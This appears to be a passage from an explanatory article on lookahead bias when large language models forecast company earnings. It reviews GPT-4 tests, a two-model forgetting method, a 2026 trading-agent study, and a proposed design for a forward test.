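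GPT-4 was more accurate for large companies, which appear more often in its training data, but the network's accuracy depended even more on size. For companies one standard deviation smaller, accuracy was 5.5 points lower for the network and 3.4 points lower for GPT-4.

For the most direct check, Kim and colleagues used accounts for 2022 to forecast earnings for 2023. Companies published those earnings in early 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023. GPT-4 got 58.96% of the forecasts right and the network 59.10%. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) developed some of the first direct tests for the bias in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, and Kim and colleagues credit them with the view that a test outside the training period is the most effective.

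One year's score is weak evidence, though. Chance alone could move it by nearly two percentage points either way in a year with about 2,800 companies, the average number. The true uncertainty is larger because a strong or weak economy affects many companies at once. GPT-4's accuracy was 59.0% for 2019 but only 54.4% for 2021. A single year's score also needs to be compared with the share of companies whose earnings rose that year, because always predicting a rise would score the same as that share.

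Even so, these checks suggest that most of GPT-4's accuracy in this experiment is unlikely to have come from memory. Levy's warning applies more strongly when a forecast uses a company's name, its dates or the text of its announcements.

### Forgetting the future

Researchers have also tried to prevent the bias instead of measuring it. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to correct a large one. They train one small model on the information to be forgotten, such as events after 2010, and the other on information to be kept. Each time the large model chooses a token, they adjust its scores:

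new score = large model's score + α × ("keep" model's score − "forget" model's score)

The correction lowers the score of any token to which only the "forget" model gives a high probability, and α sets its strength. In tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B became much less likely to name the real target when asked which company a firm should acquire. Its performance on general questions hardly changed.

They did not test forecasts of annual earnings. The large model's weights also stay the same, so it still contains the information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make a similar objection to training a model to forget, because an outsider can't tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped showing it.

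A model trained only on text from before a certain date avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues mention one with four billion weights, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for such models. But these models are much smaller than leading GPT models, and GPT-3.5's poor result suggests that a weak model may fail at forecasting even if a strong one can forecast without having seen the outcomes in training.

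### A test with 2026 models

The available evidence on current models comes from trading, not from forecasts of annual earnings. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested trading agents built on five models on 598 earnings announcements by large American companies. Each agent saw headlines, prices and similar information from before the announcement, then decided whether to bet on the share price rising or falling. It did this once with the company's name and once without it.

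No agent beat the strategy of buying before every announcement. An agent using a Gemini model gained 0.33% per announcement when it was given the company's name and the event came before the end of its training data. On later events it lost 0.26%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, given only a ticker symbol and dates, predicted the direction of the price correctly 59.2% of the time before its training data ended and 53.3% afterwards.

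That last difference fits Wang's conclusion that the models' only advantage was memory but doesn't prove it, because chance could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points even if the 598 announcements were split equally between the two periods.

Wang's results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues either, because share prices respond to surprises. If investors expect the invented company's profit to rise by 10% and it rises by 5%, a forecast of higher earnings is right, but the share price will probably fall. Investors can read the same accounts as the model, so trading on a correct forecast can still earn nothing.

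A clean test of forecasting from statements would use outcomes that don't yet exist. When companies start to publish their 2026 accounts in early 2027, researchers could give them to a fixed version of a 2026 model, publish its forecasts immediately, and check them against 2027 earnings in early 2028. They wouldn't need to trust a developer's statement about when the training data ended. They could get results sooner by using quarterly accounts and comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

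The design should also separate the two sides of Levy's argument. In one version, the model would calculate the ratios itself, and in another, a program would supply them. Any improvement in the second version would show how much arithmetic errors had reduced accuracy. A third version that added companies' names would show how much the model uses what it learned about them in training. Running the same versions on old accounts, with the original figures and then with all of them multiplied by a constant, would show how much recall inflates the results of a backtest, a trial of a forecasting method on past data.

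Researchers should test the forecasts against a trained network, analysts' forecasts from the same date and the rule of always predicting a rise, as well as against chance. They should also decide in advance how to count companies that fail or merge before their next accounts, since leaving them out could make forecasting look easier than it is. If companies' results were independent, a test of about 950 companies would have an 80% chance of telling 60% accuracy from 55.5%. The results aren't independent, so the test should cover several years.

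Nobody appears to have published such a test with a 2026 model. Wang's study includes announcements from July 2026 onwards, after the training data of all five models ended, and no agent reliably made money on them. However, the study measures share prices rather than earnings. The closest test for annual earnings is still the single year that Kim and colleagues forecast with GPT-4.
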